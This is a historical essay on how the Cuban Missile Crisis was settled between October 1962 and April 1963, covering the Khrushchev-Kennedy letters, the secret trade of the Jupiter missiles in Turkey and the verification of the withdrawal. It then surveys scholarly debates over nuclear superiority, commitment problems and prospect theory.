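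Delay did not clearly favor Kennedy, though. Each launcher that became ready made a strike more dangerous, and so made the threat of one somewhat less credible. On 25 October McNamara worried that American pressure had reached a "plateau," and ExComm considered an air strike, negotiation and a gradually tighter economic blockade.

The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) shows the group still undecided about its next step on the morning of 26 October. Ball wanted agreement that it would be to stop oil shipments. Kennedy suggested justifying this by saying that the fuel helped make the missiles operational. Dillon objected that an oil embargo would lead to a confrontation over Soviet ships, when the dispute was about missiles, and said he would rather act against the missiles. Rusk asked for a delay of at least 24 hours so as not to upset the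 talks at the United Nations. Kennedy postponed the decision, but he ordered more daytime flights over Cuba and told officials to publicize the continuing work on the missile sites.

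## The settlement and the removal of the weapons, 26 October 1962 to April 1963

While ExComm debated its next step on the morning of 26 October, the American embassy in Moscow already had an offer from Khrushchev. His messenger had delivered it at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate and cable it, and it did not reach the White House until 9:15 that evening, according to a note on the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962).

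### The two Soviet letters

On 25 October, Khrushchev decided roughly what to offer. Notes of that day's Presidium meeting, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), show him proposing to "dismantle the missile installations" in return for "a commitment not to touch Cuba." He was also willing to let United Nations inspectors verify the work, and his colleagues approved.

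Khrushchev was much vaguer in the letter itself, which the JFK Library reproduces as *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He denied that the missiles were offensive and compared them to a cannon, which can defend a border or prepare an attack. He warned that he and Kennedy had tied "the knot of war" in a rope, and that the more they pulled, the tighter it would become. He proposed that Soviet ships carry no more arms to Cuba and that the United States declare that it would not invade or support an invasion. "The necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba" would then disappear. He did not say that the missiles would leave with the specialists, though the Americans reasonably assumed he meant this.

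On 27 October Khrushchev asked for more. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he told his colleagues that the Americans had probably given up on attacking Cuba, though he could not guarantee it. He said the conflict would not end until the Soviets satisfied the Americans and admitted that the R-12s were there. But if they also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious." He was now prepared to give up the missiles, and was trying to get better terms because he felt less threatened.

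In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev offered to remove from Cuba "the means which you regard as offensive" if the United States removed "its analogous means from Turkey." He did not mention Pakistan. The Soviet Union would promise not to invade Turkey, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Inspectors acceptable to both sides would check the work on the spot, with the permission of Cuba and Turkey. He suggested a time limit of two or three weeks, and no more than a month. At Castro's request, he also stated that Soviet officers controlled the weapons.

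Moscow radio broadcast the letter at 5 p.m., which informed Washington almost at once but also made the demand public. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, had thought the first letter offered "a surprisingly cheap bargain." In *Memorandum from Hilsman to Rusk, October 27*, he warned that merely mentioning negotiations over the Jupiters would disturb relations with Turkey and NATO. He also thought Khrushchev was playing for time to finish the missiles. Kennedy could probably have accepted the trade more easily if Khrushchev had proposed it in private.

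### The dangers of 27 October

That day a Soviet antiaircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had ordered the launch without asking Moscow. Earlier in the week, Kennedy and his advisers had planned to bomb the antiaircraft site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy now decided to wait. Hilsman wrote that no one could predict with certainty how the Soviets would react to such a strike. He thought they might begin by shooting down another plane, but could not keep losing antiaircraft sites in return for U-2s for long, and might then attack American forces elsewhere.

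Another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over northeastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The pilot got home. Neither leader had known about the flight in advance. In his public message the next day, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, Khrushchev complained that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

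Castro, meanwhile, had become convinced that the Americans were about to invade. He wrote to Khrushchev urging him to use nuclear weapons against the United States if they did. According to the National Security Archive, Khrushchev told Novotny that he and his colleagues were "completely aghast," since Cuba would be the first to vanish from the earth. The letter arrived around the time Khrushchev made his final decision, so it may have confirmed the decision rather than caused it.

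Khrushchev was already worried about losing control of the weapons. On 27 October Malinovsky ordered the Soviet commander in Cuba not to use tactical nuclear weapons without instructions from Moscow. The shooting down of Anderson's plane was so alarming partly because officers who would fire an antiaircraft missile on their own initiative might also use a nuclear weapon against an invasion, whatever their orders.

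### Kennedy's public and private answers

Kennedy was more willing to trade the Jupiters than most of his advisers were. He told ExComm that it would be hard to justify invading Cuba if he could have removed the Soviet missiles by giving up the ones in Turkey. If that became part of the record, he said, "then you don't have a very good war."

In the traditional account, which the History News Network describes, Robert Kennedy suggested accepting the first letter and ignoring the second. People later called this the "Trollope ploy," after the Victorian novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines might treat a casual gesture as a proposal of marriage. This account describes the public reply fairly well but leaves out the private one.

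In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, Kennedy (1962) insisted that work on the missile bases stop first and that the weapons be made inoperable under United Nations arrangements. He set out what he called the key elements of Khrushchev's proposals. The Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations supervision and send no more. Once arrangements were in place to ensure this, the United States would lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba." Khrushchev had not promised all this in his first letter, but had hinted at it, and Kennedy restated the hint as a definite offer. Kennedy did not mention Turkey, but warned that bringing in wider questions of European security would make the crisis worse.

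Before Robert Kennedy took this message to Dobrynin, nine men met in the president's office. Rusk suggested adding an oral assurance that the missiles would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. In a passage reprinted by the National Security Archive, Bundy recalled that they agreed to tell nobody else and to treat the assurance as void if the Soviets mentioned it in public.

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. Dobrynin described the meeting to Moscow that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy gave his account in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), dated three days later.

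| Subject | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey | The president saw no insurmountable difficulty and was ready to agree with Khrushchev | There could be "no quid pro quo"; NATO would have to decide |
| Timing | At least four to five months, because of NATO procedures | He was sure the matter could be resolved in four or five months (someone crossed this sentence out by hand) |
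| Secrecy | The president could say nothing in public about Turkey | No mention |
| Reply | By the next day, as a request and "not an ultimatum" | A commitment by the next day, as "a statement of fact" and not an ultimatum |
| If the missiles stayed | The United States might bomb them, the Soviets would respond in Europe, and millions would die | The United States would remove them, and there would be dead Russians as well as dead Americans |
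| Cuban conduct | No condition | Cuba would have to end subversion in Latin America |

Dobrynin's and Robert Kennedy's accounts agree on the deadline, the threat and the four or five months. They disagree about whether the Jupiters were part of the bargain, and Dobrynin's is more convincing. He wrote it the same night, for superiors who needed to know exactly what Kennedy was offering. Robert Kennedy wrote his on 30 October, after Khrushchev had sent a letter recording the trade, which gave him a reason to put a denial on file.

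Dobrynin had delivered that letter on 29 October. Khrushchev wrote that he understood why the president could not discuss Turkey publicly, but that his own proposals took the promise about the bases into account. Robert Kennedy gave the letter back the next day. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" but would not put it in writing, because a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career." He offered his word instead, and pointed out that his brother had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw American troops from Thailand.

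Robert Kennedy again recorded the conversation differently. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could never be any "deal or arrangement" over Turkey, and that Dobrynin said he understood. Kennedy added that he expected to resolve the matter with NATO within four or five months. This distinction between a deal and an expectation allowed the Americans to deny a bargain while carrying it out.

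Khrushchev's memoirs made the meeting sound even more dramatic, claiming that Robert Kennedy had feared the American military might overthrow the president. Rusk denied there was any such danger, and nothing in Dobrynin's cable supports the claim. Robert Kennedy had said only that some generals, and others, were "itching for a fight."

The president had also prepared a fallback. Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had arranged for a former United Nations official, Andrew Cordier, to be ready to ask U Thant, the acting secretary-general, to propose the trade publicly. Kennedy could then have accepted it as a United Nations proposal instead of a Soviet demand. He never had to decide whether to use this plan, so it does not prove he would have made the trade publicly, but it suggests he was seriously considering it.

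### Khrushchev's decision on 28 October

The Presidium met again on Sunday 28 October. Notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) begin with two decisions: an order for Soviet forces to retaliate if attacked, and the statement "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." Khrushchev then dictated letters to Kennedy and Castro. Dobrynin's report on his meeting with Robert Kennedy appears only in the notes of a later session that day.

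This sequence of events suggests that Khrushchev decided to withdraw before he learned of the offer on Turkey. Since he had been willing on 25 October to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, he probably would have withdrawn without the offer to remove the Jupiters. Some evidence points the other way. He told Kennedy that he had left Turkey out of his public message to respect the request for secrecy, which would mean he had seen Dobrynin's report before he sent the message. But he wrote this in the letter meant to hold Kennedy to the trade, so he had an incentive to say that his acceptance had depended on it.

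Khrushchev probably changed his mind between 27 and 28 October because he feared that events were moving too quickly. A day earlier he had thought an invasion unlikely and had time to bargain. Since then his own officers had shot down an American plane. The notes are too brief to show which piece of news mattered most, but his first recorded point on 28 October was about what Soviet forces would do if the Americans attacked.

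He announced the withdrawal over the radio, again to save time. Kennedy replied that afternoon without waiting for the official text, as he explained in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). The settlement now consisted of two public exchanges of promises and one secret one:

- The Soviet Union would dismantle the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, take them home, send no more, and let United Nations representatives verify the work.
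- The United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances that it would not invade Cuba, once the United Nations arrangements were in place.
- The United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey in four to five months, as long as the Soviets kept quiet about it.

Each leader could claim that he had achieved his aim. Khrushchev told Novotny, "I am of the opinion that we won," because he had obtained the promise not to invade. Kennedy could tell Americans that the missiles were leaving in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba, which he had already said he did not intend to do. The Jupiters were convenient to trade because they resembled the missiles in Cuba closely enough for Khrushchev to describe the exchange as equal, and because they were obsolete and Kennedy could spare them. According to Sorensen, Kennedy recognized that the promise to remove them would help Khrushchev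 explain the withdrawal to the Presidium, even if he could not boast about it elsewhere.

### Counting missiles at sea

The two leaders had agreed to inspections on Cuban soil without asking Castro, who was furious. The British ambassador in Havana, Herbert Marchant, wrote that Cuba had discovered it was "not even one of the contestants but only the prize money." Castro's demands included an end to the American embargo and exile raids, and the return of Guantánamo. He refused to admit United Nations inspectors unless they could also inspect the exiles' training camps in the United States.

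On 28 October the Presidium had discussed showing U Thant the dismantling work and letting the Red Cross inspect ships. Because Castro would not cooperate, the two governments settled on a simpler method, in which Soviet ships carried the missiles home on deck and crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could photograph and count them. The missiles left Cuba between 5 and 9 November, and the Americans counted 42.

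This worked because an R-12 was large and hard to confuse with anything else. The count was also reassuring because it came to nine more missiles than American analysts had found in Cuba. It was complete, but Washington could not be certain of that in November, because counting the missiles that left did not show whether any remained. At a White House meeting on 1 November, Rusk wondered aloud whether the withdrawal was "a gigantic hoax" (Coleman 2007, *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*). Rumors of hidden missiles continued for months.

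The removal of the warheads was much harder to check. The Aleksandrovsk carried home the warheads for the R-12s and R-14s, leaving on 5 November according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris, 2012). The CIA photographed vans for missile nose cones on the ship's deck, but American intelligence had never located the warheads in Cuba and had no known total to compare them with.

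### The bombers and the pledge

The two sides still disagreed about the Il-28 bombers. Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana, had assured Castro that Cuba would keep all the weapons Khrushchev had not promised to remove. But Khrushchev had offered to withdraw whatever Kennedy regarded as offensive, and Kennedy had asked for the removal of all weapons "capable of offensive use," so Kennedy could argue that the bombers were included. Khrushchev could reply that they were old aircraft and that the crisis had been about missiles.

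Kennedy kept the quarantine in place and American forces ready to invade. Coleman says their readiness peaked on 15 November, more than two weeks after most accounts of the crisis end. He thinks domestic politics led Kennedy to bargain slightly harder than he otherwise would have. Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers, which angered Castro, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November. The 42 bombers left Cuba in early December.

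Castro's refusal to allow inspections also gave Kennedy a reason to keep his promise conditional. On 11 December Khrushchev asked him to register it formally at the United Nations. He pointed out that he had already removed weapons that anyone could see leaving, but nobody could confirm in the same way that Kennedy had kept a promise "of a long-term nature." Kennedy replied on 14 December that he needed assurances that the weapons would not return and that Cuba would not attack its neighbors. A later memorandum, which the State Department has published with these letters, described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down," but the United States did not invade Cuba.

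### The tactical nuclear weapons

When the quarantine ended, all 98 tactical nuclear warheads for the FKR cruise missiles, Luna rockets and Il-28s were still in Cuba. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had mentioned them in their exchanges. The National Security Archive uses Soviet military reports and Mikoyan's cables to reconstruct what happened to them.

The Soviets at first meant to leave the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Crews unloaded tactical warheads from the Aleksandrovsk on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, while Khrushchev was preparing to give up the larger missiles. On 8 November Mikoyan proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons, which could have made Cuba a nuclear power. Moscow agreed the next day.

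Mikoyan changed his mind after two more weeks with Castro. Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control Castro. On 22 November he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law banned giving nuclear weapons to another country, a law he had probably invented. Castro argued that the Americans did not know about the warheads and that Cuba could hide them in caves, but Mikoyan refused. The freighter Arkhangelsk left with all 98 warheads on 1 December.

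How much Washington knew about the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba is still disputed. McNamara said decades later that the administration had never believed there were any. The National Security Archive broadly agrees, noting that American analysts mistook the FKRs for conventional coastal defense missiles. But Coleman shows that officials knew about the Luna launchers by 26 October and considered that they might have nuclear warheads. In November McCone warned Kennedy that short-range missiles remained on the island. Kennedy knew of a possible danger and was willing to accept it, but he did not know how many warheads there were or that the FKRs were nuclear.

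The Soviets removed these weapons because they distrusted Castro, without any American demand or inspection. Verification at sea had worked for missiles that the Americans had already identified, but it would not have revealed the 98 warheads if Khrushchev had left them in Cuba.

### Removing the Jupiters

Kennedy then had to keep his side of the secret bargain. As Bernstein points out in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, Kennedy could not simply order the Jupiters home, because Turkey owned the missiles and the United States owned the warheads. Turkey and Italy also saw the missiles as a sign of American protection. The National Security Archive (2023) describes how the administration persuaded both governments to give them up without revealing the reason.

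Officials presented the removal as modernization. Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would replace the Jupiters and be much harder for the Soviet Union to destroy. The administration removed the Italian Jupiters too, though Robert Kennedy had not offered them to Dobrynin, because removing only those in Turkey would have looked suspicious. Fanfani agreed in January 1963. The Turkish generals took longer and asked for Turkish sailors on the submarines. Washington refused, but it reversed planned cuts in military aid, agreed to deliver fighter-bombers early, and sent the Polaris submarine Sam Houston to the port of Izmir.

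McNamara put the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, in charge of removing the missiles from Turkey and told him not to ask why. In March the State Department instructed its embassies to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. American crews began dismantling the missiles on 15 April 1963, and the last one came down on 24 April, almost six months after the promise and about a month later than Robert Kennedy had suggested.

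### The cost of secrecy

Kennedy had good reasons to keep the trade secret. If it had been public, every ally would have seen that the United States might give up weapons meant for that ally's defense when the Soviet Union threatened America. It would also have hurt Kennedy politically just over a week before the congressional elections. Secrecy made the concession possible, but it meant Khrushchev could not show the world what he had gained.

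Kennedy lied about the trade as well as keeping it secret. On 28 October he told the former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover that he had rejected it or that Khrushchev had dropped it. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how he then secretly edited a magazine article by two friends, Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop. Kennedy himself wrote a line, attributed in the article to an unnamed official, that accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich," meaning a shameful surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938, because Stevenson had favored trading bases.

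Robert Kennedy's account of the meeting with Dobrynin appeared in *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death. According to the book, he predicted that the Jupiters would soon be gone but refused any bargain over them. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that the original diary was "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal, and that he had cut this when he edited the book. Bundy had acknowledged the private assurance in 1988. Dobrynin's cable became public only in the 1990s.

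For more than two decades, most people who studied the crisis believed that Kennedy had made Khrushchev back down without giving up any American weapons. Even the Pentagon officials who drafted lessons from the crisis that November did not know about the Jupiter trade, and they credited the outcome to American readiness to use force. They were partly right, because the Presidium notes suggest that fear of an American attack moved Khrushchev more than the Jupiters did. But without knowing about the trade, people did not see how far Kennedy was willing to go to avoid attacking, and later officials learned that they could expect an opponent to retreat without a concession.

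Some of the secrecy continued after it no longer served any purpose. Unredacted (2012) reported that Pentagon reviewers were still removing references to the Jupiters in Turkey from Gilpatric's notes of the ExComm meetings, half a century after he wrote them.

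## What scholars have concluded about the outcome since 1962

Those who credited the outcome to American strength could have meant the United States' much larger nuclear arsenal or its overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba. Scholars still disagree about whether the nuclear lead made any difference.

### Nuclear superiority in the documents

Trachtenberg (1985), in *The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, was among the first historians to use the White House recordings to examine whether the nuclear balance mattered. He found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers took a tough line because they had counted weapons and knew they were ahead. But he thought the balance had affected Moscow, which never put its nuclear forces on an alert comparable to the American one. Soviet leaders may have feared that visible preparations would provoke an American first strike. He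 concluded that the balance had mattered in 1962, but that this offered little guidance on what weapons a country should buy.

Garthoff told a 1987 conference that General Power, an American commander, had sent his uncoded alert message to "rub the Soviets' noses in their nuclear inferiority," as Welch and Blight (1987) report in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. McNamara learned of the message only at that conference.

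Richard Betts compared about a dozen Cold War confrontations in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) and found that neither greater nuclear power nor higher stakes consistently explained which side prevailed. American presidents were more willing to hint at nuclear war when the United States was ahead, but they seldom thought through what they would do if the hint failed. They also did not believe that superiority would keep the damage to their own country tolerable.

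Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue that nuclear superiority gave Kennedy no leverage. They note that after the crisis he told McNamara that what the Soviets had in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me." They call his conduct "performative superiority," meaning that he displayed resolve in public while making concessions in private. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) similarly finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was a crucial influence on what key ExComm members recommended.

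This argument is convincing about Kennedy but tells us less about Khrushchev. A nuclear lead can frighten the weaker side's leader even if it gives the stronger side's leader no comfort. Preble and Ruiz accept that superiority could frighten an adversary but deny that it could compel one. That distinction is hard to maintain for October 1962, because Khrushchev withdrew the missiles largely out of fear of what the Americans would do next.

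It is harder to tell whether Khrushchev feared the size of the American arsenal or simply any nuclear war. Berlin offers a partial comparison, because the Soviet Union had the stronger local forces there and Khrushchev still held back. American conventional strength around Cuba therefore cannot fully explain his caution. But a much smaller American arsenal might have restrained him in Berlin just as well.

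### The statistical dispute

Political scientists have tried to overcome the limits of a single case by comparing many cases. Two studies in the January 2013 issue of the journal International Organization reached apparently opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, treats a crisis as a contest in which each side can keep raising the risk of war until the other gives way. If a leader values winning at 10 and war at minus 100, both relative to conceding, he should hold out as long as the chance of war is below about 9 percent (10 divided by 110). An opponent who values winning equally but war at minus 200 should give way at just under 5 percent. A state with more nuclear weapons can expect to suffer less in a war, so it can accept a greater risk of one.

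Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, doubt that nuclear threats are believable when the aim is to change the status quo. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and a state that used them to extract a concession would face an enormous international backlash, usually for the sake of something it had been living without.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
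|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 observations | More than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| What counts as success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target gave in to the demand |
| Success rates | 53 percent for the side with more nuclear weapons, 15 percent for the side with fewer | 20 percent for nuclear-armed states, more than 30 percent for others |
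| Conclusion after statistical controls | Superiority makes victory more likely | Nuclear weapons do not make threats more likely to succeed |

Kroenig compares nuclear-armed states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear-armed states with states that have no nuclear weapons. The two results could both be right if a larger arsenal helps against another nuclear power but nuclear weapons generally do little to make threats succeed.

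The two sides also attacked each other's methods. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that Kroenig counted the Cuban crisis twice, once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat, which they compared to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. They also objected that he ignored alliances. His dataset codes the Berlin Wall crisis as a loss for the United States, which had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. But Kroenig also compared the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, which turned the same crisis into four observations in favor of superiority. When Sechser and Fuhrmann added allies' weapons together, the effect of superiority disappeared.

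Kroenig answered in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that both sides in a crisis can fail, so each side's result is worth recording. When he counted each crisis only once, a superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of them and an inferior state in 20 percent. He called it unreasonable to pool allied arsenals, because the United States had worked against Britain and France in the Suez crisis. His result also held when he removed every state with a nuclear-armed protector.

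Kroenig was harsher about the rival dataset. Some of its results implied that militarily weaker states made more successful threats, which he found so implausible that he thought the data must be flawed. Weak states may threaten only when they expect to win, which could explain the results, but Kroenig says the statistical tests in the rival study's appendix rule this out.

Some of the cases Kroenig treats as victories look doubtful as evidence about coercion. In the Congo in 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. The United States made no demand of Moscow and got no concession from it, but Kroenig counts the case as an American win. He replied that deterrence and compellence are often hard to separate, and asked which of them the Cuban crisis was. It was both, because Kennedy's September warnings tried to deter the Soviets but came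 too late, and his October demand was compellence that worked once he added concessions.

Later studies have mostly weakened the case for superiority. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis and found that the result depended heavily on how the cases were coded and the model was built. A secure second-strike capability predicted outcomes better than a larger arsenal did. Charles Glaser, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, objected that Kroenig underestimates how badly even the smaller arsenal could damage the stronger country. This matters because, in the earlier arithmetic, if war did damage of 1,000 and 1,100 to the two sides instead of 100 and 200, their limits would be about 1.0 and 0.9 percent, and the stronger side would have almost no advantage.

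Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, separated crises between roughly equal arsenals from those between very unequal ones, trying every possible dividing line. Having slightly more weapons was associated with winning, but the advantage disappeared once one side had at least twice as many. According to Sukin's summary of the work in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), the weaker state deterred its adversary 82 percent of the time when the ratio was at least eighteen to one. She and Fanlo think this is because a much weaker state gives way before a crisis starts unless its survival is at stake, so the weak states that do enter crises are unusually determined.

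The Soviet stockpile in 1962 was about an eighth the size of the American one, a ratio within the range where nuclear superiority brought no general advantage. Khrushchev still backed down. He could do so because the Soviet Union would survive without missiles in Cuba.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that most studies on both sides neglect this kind of selection. If nuclear weapons work by deterring challenges, a list of crises will leave out their successes. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, offer another reason for the conflicting findings. Crises differ in how much either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation, so nuclear superiority may matter in some crises but not others.

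Scholars can conclude very little about Cuba itself from the numbers. Kroenig counts the crisis as an American victory in his data, but Kennedy secretly gave up the Jupiter missiles and publicly promised not to invade Cuba. Morgan finds that recent histories tend to treat the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe. Soviet forces did not go on alert, which suggests that American superiority made Khrushchev more cautious, but nobody has shown that he would have kept the missiles in Cuba if the two arsenals had been equal.

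### When a shift in power leads to war

One contributor to a Good Authority discussion of the 2013 studies complained that the studies' variables were many steps removed from the decisions they were meant to explain, and called for better theory. The most useful theory for explaining the Cuban crisis concerns changes in the balance of power rather than its level.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both prefer. One reason they may fight anyway is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell generalized the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even if each side knows exactly how strong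 the other is.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each of them. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 40 percent chance next year. War would reduce each side's payoff by 10.

- If the declining state fights today, it can expect 60: a 70 percent chance of winning 100, minus its costs of 10.
- If it waits, the rising state can expect 50 from a war next year: a 60 percent chance of winning 100, minus 10. The rising state will therefore insist on keeping at least 50, which leaves at most 50 for the declining state.
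- Since 60 is more than 50, the declining state attacks now.

Both states would do better if the rising state promised to hand over 65 next year. The declining state would get 65 instead of 60, and the rising state would keep 35 instead of the 20 it could expect from a war today. But next year the rising state could get 50 by fighting, so it would break the promise. The declining state knows this, so it does not believe the promise.

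In general, the declining state attacks when the expected shift is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the shift is 30 (from 70 to 40) and the combined losses are 20. If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60 percent, the shift would be 10 and it would do better to wait. It would also wait if each side would lose 20 by fighting, since the combined losses of 40 would exceed the shift.

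The missiles in Cuba would have caused a fairly small shift in power, while a nuclear war would have been enormously destructive. Suppose everything the two governments were contesting, including Berlin, was worth 100, and the missiles would have moved 10 of it from the American side to the Soviet. Suppose also that each country would have lost ten times the whole stake in a nuclear war, or 2,000 between them. Attacking would have made sense only if the chance of nuclear war was below half of one percent, even leaving out the losses from conventional fighting. If hundreds more missiles had followed and the shift had been 50, the limit would still have been only 2.5 percent.

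These figures are invented, but they can be changed a great deal without making an attack attractive. They also help explain why LeMay, who expected no Soviet reprisal, wanted to attack and Kennedy did not.

Khrushchev could also reverse the 1962 shift by removing the missiles that had caused it. A promise never to use them to put pressure on Berlin would have been worthless, because he could have broken it whenever he liked. Removing them was a much better guarantee, because bringing them back would have required a long and visible sea voyage. The commitment problem then moved to the American pledge not to invade Cuba, which Washington would always be strong enough to break.

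In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added uncertainty about the rival's program to the analysis. If a state can see a rival's military program clearly and would attack to stop it, the rival has no reason to start one, so there is no war. War becomes a danger when the program is hard to see, because the rival may start one in secret and the other state may attack one that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. But if attacking would hurt the state more than the program threatens to, the state will tolerate even a program it can see.

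Khrushchev's plan depended on moving from a hidden program, the second of these situations, to a visible one too dangerous to attack, the third. The U-2 photographs exposed the missiles before they were too dangerous to attack. The photographs made an attack possible, but they also let Kennedy demand the removal of specific weapons at known sites and later watch them leave. With only rumors of missiles, he would have found it much harder to know what to bargain for or when to stop.

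### Risk-taking to avoid losses

Power-shift theory explains why Kennedy might have attacked, but not why Khrushchev took such a poor gamble. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers an answer. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point and take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In one experiment, 80 percent of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

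In *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001), Mark Haas concluded that prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, fitted the leaders' main decisions better than expected-utility theory, in which leaders weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. Kennedy and Khrushchev both accepted a serious risk of disaster to avoid losing something they thought they already had.

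Khrushchev had a lot to lose in the spring of 1962. The Gilpatric speech had exposed his missile claims, his farm policy was failing, and he feared losing Cuba to an American invasion or to Chinese influence. His missile specialists told him it would take years to catch up with the Americans. Morgan thinks having so much to lose explains why feeling weak made him bolder instead of more careful. It might also explain why he answered Kennedy's warning in September by sending more tactical nuclear weapons.

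Khrushchev compared this kind of risk-taking to filling a glass very slowly until the water stands a little above the rim. He wanted to keep tension at that level without letting it spill over.

Kennedy also had something to lose, since he considered a Cuba without Soviet missiles normal. So each leader could see himself as defending what he had against the other's aggression. Such a confrontation is more dangerous than a contest in which one side knows it is trying to gain something.

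The weakness of prospect theory is that its reference point is easy to choose after the fact. The documents support both the view that Khrushchev was avoiding the loss of Cuba and the view that he was pursuing a gain in the nuclear balance. By 28 October the missiles were in Cuba and withdrawing them was a loss, yet he accepted it. Supporters can reply that he was by then avoiding a much larger loss, but an argument this flexible is hard to refute. Prospect theory is most useful as a warning against assuming that an opponent will not make a bad bet, as the CIA's estimators did in September 1962.

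### How close war came

Theodore Voorhees argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020) that the missile crisis carried little danger of nuclear war. He compares it with the tank confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie a year earlier. In both, he says, Kennedy and Khrushchev struck warlike poses in public while working privately toward a settlement that neither wanted to jeopardize. Much of the record supports him, including Khrushchev's restraint at sea and in Berlin and Kennedy's decision not to retaliate after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba.

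Plokhy, by contrast, argues in *Nuclear Folly* that both leaders repeatedly misread each other and had less control over events than they thought. In his account, they avoided war because both feared it and because they were lucky.

The participants also disagreed about how likely war had been. Kennedy later told Sorensen that the chance had seemed to him between one in three and even. Bundy thought it had been small, given how cautious both leaders were, but still much too large for comfort.

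Morgan makes the most detailed case that the danger was serious, by asking what would have happened if Khrushchev had not agreed on 28 October. Kennedy had told the military to be ready to attack on the 29th or 30th. Soviet troops near Guantánamo had three cruise missiles aimed at the base, which held some 5,000 marines. Each missile had a 14-kiloton warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The warheads had no locks, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched the missiles. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, later wrote that tactical nuclear weapons were the only way to repel a massive assault, because the Soviets were outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms.

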